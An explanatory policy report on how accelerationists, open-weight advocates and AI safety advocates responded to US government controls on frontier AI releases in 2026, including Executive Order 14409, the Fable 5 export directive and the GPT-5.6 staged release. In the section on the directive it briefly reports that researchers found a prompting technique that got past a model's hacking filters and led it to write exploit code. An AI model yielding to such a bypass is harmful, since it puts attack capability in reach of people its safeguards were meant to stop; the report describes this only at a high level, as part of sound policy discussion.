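# How accelerationists, open-source advocates and AI safety advocates respond to government control of frontier AI releases

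## Who argues about government control of AI releases, and what do the terms mean?

Government control of AI releases means any government power to delay, limit, set conditions on or reverse public access to an artificial intelligence model. In the United States, it was mostly a proposal until 2026. Between April and June of that year, the company Anthropic announced a model with strong hacking abilities, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show such models to the government early, and Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers after receiving an export-control directive. Accelerationists, open-source advocates and AI safety advocates had already been arguing about such powers for three years, but mostly about hypothetical cases.

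The argument concerns frontier models, a term with at least three meanings. In the ordinary sense, which the Center for American Progress uses in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, they are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the category changes as the technology advances. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserve the term for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Trump's order uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A model could therefore be the most advanced in most respects but fall outside the order because it is poor at hacking.

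### What it means to release a model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it answers a question. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Nearly all of the dispute stems from the developer's choice to keep the weights or give them away.

If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it sells access to the model. Users reach it through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can filter requests, look for signs of misuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model.

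If a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek with R1, anyone can download the model, run it privately, adapt it and remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the weights once they are out. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies people already have.

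*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Developers do use the options in between, but for a government that wants to control releases, the step at which the weights leave the company's servers matters far more than any other.

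"Open-weight" and "open source" also mean different things, although people on every side of the argument mix them up. The Open Source Initiative's widely cited definition requires the complete code for training and running a system, detailed information about its training data, and the freedom to use and change the system for any purpose. Most downloadable models lack at least one of these. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence conditions and come without the training code.

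Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the largest version of Llama 3.1 needed at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, not including servers. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

### From voluntary testing to withdrawal

Developers have long staged their own releases and restricted their own services. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the point that the best-known academic schemes for graded access describe decisions a developer takes about its own interface. Release control begins when a government takes a hand in those decisions. Its main forms run roughly from weak to strong:

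1. Under voluntary testing, a company lets government evaluators examine a model and keeps the decision to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements of this kind with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
2. Notification means that the company tells the government what it is building but need not wait for an answer. President Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 required this from developers of the largest models.
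3. A waiting period gives officials a fixed time with the model before others receive it. Trump's Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for up to 30 days, on a voluntary basis.
4. In a staged release, selected users get the model first and the public gets it later. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in this way on 26 June 2026, at the government's request.
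5. A licence makes it unlawful to release a model without official permission. Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration is a common comparison.
6. Withdrawal ends access after release. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone after a directive to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*; the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert records.

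The list's ranking is only approximate. A brief compulsory delay may burden a company less than a staged release lasting months, and a voluntary arrangement can leave a company little choice if refusing would do it serious harm. The 30 days in Trump's order come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, not before the public launch. The same section of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

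Critics think the clause has lost much of its force. They describe the result as de facto licensing, meaning that the system is voluntary on paper but companies wait for official approval anyway. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step taken in 2026 created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. This is a plausible inference about OpenAI's motives. If a company refused such a request and faced no penalty, that would show the system is voluntary in practice.

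An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it is published, so a government that wants a say over it must act before then. Open-weight developers therefore have the most to lose from controls before release, and people who worry about catastrophic misuse have the strongest reason to want such controls on open-weight models.

### Three communities

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that most restrictions on it do harm. They expect it to bring large gains in prosperity and national strength, and they fear that cautious officials will prevent these gains or let China make them first. Some belong to an online movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon promoted under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023, is better known. David Sacks,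 Trump's former AI adviser, has more direct influence. Trump postponed signing a broader version of his order, planned for 21 May 2026, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, as Mitchell wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Not everyone who argues this way accepts the accelerationist label.

Open-source and open-weight advocates want people to be able to download, study and modify models. They worry about depending on a handful of companies that can raise prices, monitor users or cut off service, and they suspect that release rules will entrench those companies. The advocates include Hugging Face (a platform where developers share models), the Open Source Initiative, the research group EleutherAI and some very large firms. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories of a July 2026 letter in favour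 of open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Nvidia makes the chips on which many downloaded models run, so the position it supports also helps its sales.

The AI safety community consists of researchers, advocates and funders whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They worry about models that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and they fear that competition will push companies to release such models before anyone understands them. Representative organizations include the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Most of the community wants outside testing before release, and some members want much stricter controls. Mark and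 Scher (2025), the second of whom works at MIRI, defend "approval regulation" in *Governing AI R&D*. Under this system, a developer would have to demonstrate safety to the government before training a model, publishing its weights or opening an API to it.

### Where the lines blur

These groups overlap. *Beyond Release* has a lead author from Hugging Face and co-authors including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, though a note on the paper warns that authorship does not mean agreement with all of it. Safety researchers also see benefits in open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits them with distributing power and making models easier to study, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse even if the developer builds in safeguards.

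People within each community also disagree. An accelerationist who is content with closed models as long as they arrive quickly may have little in common with a programmer who opposes licensing because she wants the weights. Truthout accuses the July letter's signatories of borrowing open source's democratic reputation for products that the public neither owns nor governs. Some safety advocates work at the companies they want to slow down. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers organised another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development and drew more than 1,300 signatures.

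AI companies take part in the debate both as the businesses that any rule would bind and as lobbyists for rules they could accept. National-security officials have become central because Trump's order has the NSA decide which models are covered, while the Treasury and the Departments of War and Homeland Security share the job of designing the voluntary framework. These officials are mainly interested in cyberattack and cyberdefence, which are only part of what the safety community worries about.

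Civil-liberties groups also question whether the government may forbid publication in advance. The leading precedent dates from the 1990s, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, backed Daniel Bernstein's challenge to a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal district court agreed with him that the software was speech. Mark and Scher doubt that this would help a developer of open-weight models much, because they think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They acknowledge that the law on software as speech is unsettled. Secrecy is a related complaint. The government had not published the directive when Anthropic disabled its two models in June 2026, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

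### History: the licensing proposals of 2023 and the Biden order

Licensing entered mainstream American debate at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told senators that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards, as Understanding AI reported in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BigDATAwire (2023) reported that AI experts split immediately, with some applauding the proposal and others treating it with disdain.

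Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues made a version of this argument in an academic paper. They argued that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement. One option for enforcement was to license the deployment of frontier models, and perhaps their development. They warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. People who suspected that large companies wanted rules to keep out small ones could point out that several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

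Biden's Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need a licence or any other permission to release a model. The order used the number of operations as a proxy for danger because a company can estimate it before it knows what a model can do. The proxy is crude because better data and algorithms can produce equally capable models with less computation. Anderljung and colleagues had noted this problem when they suggested a threshold of this type as a starting point. Trump's 2026 order instead relies on tests of what a model can do, though only in cyber operations.

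No federal licensing law followed, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models, in 2024. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Seventeen months later his administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which Altman publicly announced as "bad news". Altman may not have changed his mind since 2023, when he asked for an agency that would enforce safety standards, because the 2026 request had no licensing statute behind it.

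## What has the US government done to control releases since April 2026?

The events behind Altman's "bad news" began in early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a software maker does not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. It let selected organisations use the model for defence through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon previewed a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to a chosen group. The think tank CSIS observed in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that companies were setting the pace and officials were reacting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, and federal agencies scrambled to get access.

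In these weeks, officials discussed stronger measures than they adopted. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for new medicines. The administration also considered requiring developers to show models to the government before release. Technology companies and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside NIST, had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models.

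On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an executive order extending this arrangement. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

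The abandoned draft of the executive order provided only for voluntary sharing, as CSIS reports. Gizmodo published the whole draft in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, and it contains no duty to submit a model and no power to compel one. Developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days. The draft also had the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing that later appeared in the signed order. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* instead describes the draft as a mandatory 90-day review, with formal powers of evaluation for the government. That article may describe the compulsory schemes that officials had discussed earlier.

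The order Trump signed on 2 June was therefore less of a retreat than it looked. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two texts and finds two notable differences. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce, whose department acted ten days after the signing, joined the officials the framework's drafters must consult.

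### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order gives the procedure for a new model:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult the White House chief of staff, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce, and they may share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
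2. **Designation.** A model whose abilities exceed a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether he sets the threshold or rules on each model, but the law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes it to mean that he designates the models. A developer can ask for an answer while a model is still in development.
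3. **Government access.** The developer may give the government the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The framework must protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government work together to choose the organisations that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
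5. **Public release.** The order is silent here. It sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, no standard that a model must meet and no procedure for a disagreement between the company and the government.

That last gap turned out to matter most. If a developer gives officials a model for 30 days and they dislike what they find, the procedure gives them no power to stop the launch. It also has no step for telling the developer that it may go ahead.

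The order's disclaimer about licensing is also narrower than either side sometimes suggests. It only prevents anyone from reading *Section 3* as authority for mandatory licensing, and Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws grant to a department. An official could therefore block a model under a different law and still comply with the order's wording, although this would break with the policy that most readers took from it. Tech Policy Press read the disclaimer more broadly when it wrote that both versions of the order explicitly forbid an "FDA for AI", as did the Center for American Progress when it called the later action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the clause.

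At first, the procedure looked unlikely to have much effect. CSIS expected little practical change because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The Congressional Research Service said coverage could have gaps if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the software vulnerability clearinghouse the order required it to set up.

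The order did change which officials had influence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order divided testing among national-security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role, and within days officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI, which had been building expertise in public, thus lost some of its ability to show outsiders what it had found.

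### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described weeks of joint testing before release with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. Officials had raised no objection to the planned release, according to reporting by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

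At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

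The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its filters and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, the bypass gave foreigners nothing they could not get elsewhere. But the results come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, and the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence for its own position.

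There is also a case for the government's alarm. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too risky for the public. Only the safeguards separated that model from Fable 5, so it was reasonable for officials to investigate a method of bypassing them. It is harder to explain why they had to cut off every foreigner immediately to do so, when the method appeared to unlock a narrow set of tasks.

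Commerce eased its restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a letter that did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. The letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covers foreign nationals within the United States. The phrase implies that, since 12 June, Commerce had required an actual licence for foreign access to a commercial AI model.

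The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days because Anthropic did not restore access until 1 July. Some accounts therefore give the length of the shutdown as 18 days and others as 19.

Anthropic got its models back with conditions. It trained a new filter that, by its own measurement, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick's letter records an agreement to collaborate on future releases. He also wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic, which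 had complained about the lack of a proper process, now had obligations that no published rule imposed on its competitors.

Some suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Decoder considers that dispute a likely factor in the directive. The published evidence doesn't prove this, and the Amazon report gives the government another motive. A procedure with published criteria would have made it easier to tell whether the dispute played a part.

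### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-5.6. Altman had told his staff two days earlier that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during a preview, The Decoder reported. The request to limit access came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to proceed without the agreement of more agencies.

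OpenAI's public wording was milder, describing the preview as being for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", as The National reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). Sharing a list of customers only notifies officials, whereas waiting for them to approve each name amounts to a licence for each customer. Approval is the more plausible account because it matches Altman's internal message and the Associated Press report by O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Altman also complained of "the government picking the customers", in a post quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

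The preview covered three models. Sol was the most capable model OpenAI had made, while Terra and Luna were cheaper models that the Center for AI Safety said did not advance the frontier. The public cannot know whether Terra or Luna came close to the order's threshold for hacking ability, or whether OpenAI preferred to launch all three together.

In the second week of July, Commerce approved a broad launch after further government testing, according to a source who spoke to Axios and is cited in Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch*. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The 30-day period in the order doesn't cover this delay, because it comes before trusted partners get a model. The government made its decision after partners had access but before the public did, and the order gives nobody a decision to make at that stage.

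In both cases, the government also followed the order's division of labour only loosely. The order puts the NSA director in charge of designation and gives Commerce a consulting role, but Commerce shut down Fable 5, approved its return and cleared GPT-5.6, while two White House offices negotiated the preview. Lutnick's call suggests that even OpenAI, which was cooperating, had trouble working out whose agreement it needed. If the call happened as The Information described it, it is also stronger evidence of pressure than the coincidence of dates that the Center for American Progress mainly relies on.

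### The framework nobody can read

Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, and the order required one by 1 August. At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that the White House might publish a more systematic approach within days, but it did not. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported late that month that the framework was nearly final, but that the review procedure, the definition of a frontier model and whether participation was truly voluntary were still unclear. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to make it public. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know.

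The order calls for less secrecy than this. It classifies the benchmark, which has a plausible justification because detailed tests of hacking ability could help people build or hide such abilities. But it does not describe the voluntary framework as classified. Officials could publish who decides, how long each stage lasts and how to appeal without disclosing any test questions.

The most basic unknown is which models the framework covers. A participating developer can ask about its own model, but a start-up or an investor planning a year ahead cannot estimate where the threshold lies. The public also cannot tell whether a company can decline to participate without being punished, or what officials do when they find something worrying.

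The choice of trusted partners also matters, because early access to a powerful model is worth money and can offer protection from attack. Neither the selection criteria nor the partners' names are public. The Center for American Progress objects that the public would have no way of finding out if an administration secretly treated the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluded its Democratic counterpart. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this.

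The published procedure is a poor fit for open-weight models because trusted partners who receive the weights early could copy them. Section 3 does not specify how its stages would apply to a developer that plans to publish its weights, and only people who have read the framework know whether it addresses the problem.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and such a restriction could end this kind of work or make it depend on American permission.

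In the autumn the White House added new institutions but did not publish the framework. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it deals with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On that description, it concerns how companies police themselves and gives officials no power over releases. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported that month. The appointment added another senior official to an area where it was already hard to tell who was in charge.

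### Is any of this legal?

The government used export law against Fable 5 but only made a request about GPT-5.6, so the legal objections to the two actions differ.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Its regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons. It warned clients that the restriction could apply to an internal tool that calls the model through an API, if foreign employees use that tool.

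The difficulty with this theory is that Fable 5's weights stayed on the company's servers, and customers received only text. The Commerce Department told cloud companies as early as 2009 that providing remote computing capacity is not in itself an export. By the same reasoning, a model's answer would be an export only if it contained something the regulations control.

The government could reply that it was worried about the model's answers, which might include working attack code, but this would justify controlling only some answers. Or it could argue that a foreigner who can use a model at will has most of the benefit of owning it, which makes sense as policy but stretches the usual meaning of "export". The government's case looks stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may handle the weights or source code directly. Anthropic's public account mentions "national security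 authorities" but names no statute or regulation, so it does not show which theory Commerce adopted.

Export regulations generally exempt software and technology that are already public, so the Commerce Department may have more legal power over a model on a company's servers than over published weights.

The Center for American Progress argues that Trump has taken control of model releases without explicit statutory authority. That appears to be right for releases to Americans. Foreign access is more complicated because Congress did authorise export licensing, and the dispute is over how far it extends. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A company that verified its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, which would have made the same directive a much weaker control on releases.

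A challenger could invoke the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, and control over when the country may use its most advanced AI models is a strong candidate for such a power. But judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and the export statute exempts Commerce's decisions from ordinary court review. A company would have to show that the department had gone entirely beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. It would also have to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing.

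OpenAI's case involves a different rule, because officials don't need a special statute to ask a favour. But the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not use threats to make a private party suppress someone's speech. Whether the GPT-5.6 preview was lawful could therefore depend on what Lutnick said on the phone and what OpenAI reasonably thought would happen if it refused.

Both arguments raise a First Amendment question. American courts are most suspicious of speech restrictions that require the government's permission in advance. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a censor to decide promptly, seek quick review by a judge and bear the burden of justifying a ban. The published parts of the 2026 procedure contain none of these protections. But *Freedman* helps a developer only if releasing a model is protected expression, and no settled precedent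 establishes that it is.

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls AI a "powerful expressive technology". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thinks the most important legal questions in AI now concern the First Amendment, but wants advocates to get beyond the slogan that code is speech. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes him asking who outside the AI companies could sue. The companies themselves have reasons not to. A researcher who lost a tool, or a reader who lost a source of information, has less to fear from the Commerce Department but may struggle to show that the Constitution protects access to somebody else's product.

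The government's best answer is that it regulates what a model can do, not the content of its output. A court might well accept that for a model that can break into computers, particularly if the review were short and open to appeal. The answer would fail if officials made a model's political opinions a condition of release. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could do this in secret, and outsiders can't rule it out because the framework is unpublished.

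### The European and Chinese comparisons

The European Union has set out in law a power that the US government improvised. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine. Cooley notes that the EU's criteria for classifying risk are public, while the American threshold is classified. The EU also lets companies launch models without waiting for its approval, so in that respect its system is more permissive than the process OpenAI went through in June.

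China makes companies register public generative-AI services with its internet regulator, under rules from 2023. It reportedly also plans to limit exports of its best models. That would bring its policy closer to the Fable 5 directive, whose main concern is which foreigners get access. The effect could be larger in China because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of important models for anyone to download. A serious export limit would probably have to stop some of these releases, since a country cannot keep a model from foreigners once its weights are public.

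## How did accelerationists respond?

Accelerationists start from the argument that delaying AI means delaying a technology that could save lives. The best-known version is Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, in a passage that 404 Media reproduced, and he called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his argument that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what human and machine intelligence could do together. Some American opponents of release controls also fear that their own government will build a registration system like China's.

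### The case against waiting for permission

Behind their rhetoric, accelerationists have a serious point that officials who want to avoid blame will tend to delay releases too much. Everyone knows whom to blame if officials approve a model that helps someone attack a hospital, but nobody can name the patients who died because officials held back a model that would have sped up a cure.

But this argument doesn't justify a claim about "any deceleration". A delay deprives people only of what the new model would have added to the models they already have. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was offline. Anyone who counts the deaths caused by a delay must also count those caused by a reckless release. Andreessen was no more concrete in May 2026, when the podcaster Joe Rogan challenged him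 to sell AI to his listeners. He described AI as alchemy that turns sand into thought and gave no example of what it would do for anyone, according to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026).

The manifesto's economic argument is equally broad. Fortune (2023) summarises it as a belief that free markets lift people out of poverty and drive technology "continuously upward". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, is much more specific about what a delay costs. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional on 26 June 2026, he explains that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that each week of delay shortens that period. He also points out that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world. If the government let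 only a hundred or so companies use the best models, he argues, much of that capacity would have no customers, and a panic could spread to the power and battery projects that depend on AI's demand for electricity.

Ball's first point holds up better than his second. If a model has four months at the frontier, the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 used up about a tenth of that time. A delay that applied equally to every developer would hurt each one less, because its competitors would be delayed too. Ball's second point, the warning about data centres, assumes long-lasting restrictions, but the public got GPT-5.6 within two weeks. Ball also had a personal interest, because he had announced that month that he was joining OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). He disclosed this in his essay and wrote that the essay did not represent the company's views.

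Andreessen has also long complained that permission systems protect large companies from small ones. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to start-ups. Andreessen has said that Biden officials told him AI would be a game for "two or three big companies working closely with the government", and that he should not fund AI start-ups at all. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes this account at length. The account is his memory of private meetings, and he said that he was paraphrasing part of it. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance made a related argument in Paris in 2025, suggesting that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

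The events of 2026 fit this argument only in part. The companies that had to withdraw or hold back models, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among the largest, and no start-up is known to have sought approval for a model of its own. Small companies suffered mainly as customers. A start-up that wanted to build on GPT-5.6 had to wait while the partners on OpenAI's list went ahead.

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes the most careful argument that approval of models can turn into control of speech. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) traces China's registration rules to a 2022 requirement that internet platforms register their algorithms. Once the rules covered generative AI, regulators began withholding approval until models conformed to "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. Loesel thinks the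 same could happen in the United States because a company earns nothing from a model until officials let it launch. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later one might ask why the model's answers contradict federal policy.

China had an extensive censorship system before it had an algorithm registry, so its example is weak evidence of how likely an American government is to go the same way. Loesel's point about leverage doesn't depend on China, though. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic accepted conditions that no published rule required, although none of the known conditions concerned the model's opinions.

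### The June order divides Sacks and Ball

The White House was restricting access to models before it had an order to cite. In the spring it blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Ball calling this arrangement "informal, highly improvised" licensing. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relationship with the administration was already bad.

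David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in late March but still attended briefings on the draft order in May, and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. On the day of the planned signing, however, he called Trump. Politico reported that he told the president voluntary vetting would become a de facto licensing regime and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, made similar calls. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the draft.

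Sacks said publicly that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public (Grant, *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*). That was a fair description in May, but it depended on companies remaining cautious. On 9 June Anthropic decided that its filters made Fable 5 safe enough for everyone, and within days Sacks was defending the government for overruling it.

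When Trump signed the order after all, Sacks presented the result as a success. He called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying their models, and said Trump would never allow an "FDA for AI". Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* dismisses this as spin. The shorter period addressed his complaint about slow releases, but not his other objection from less than two weeks earlier, that a later administration could make the system compulsory.

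Ball, the senior drafter of Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, still thought the order was a mistake. He wrote that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He argued that if the government classified the threshold, researchers wouldn't know whether the order covered the model they were training. He also doubted that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer.

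By 26 June he considered his prediction correct because the government had shut off Fable 5 and limited GPT-5.6. He was largely right about where things were heading, but it is less clear that the order was the cause. Commerce acted against Anthropic under export law, and the GPT-5.6 talks did not follow the order's procedure either. Officials could have taken both steps even if Trump had never signed the order.

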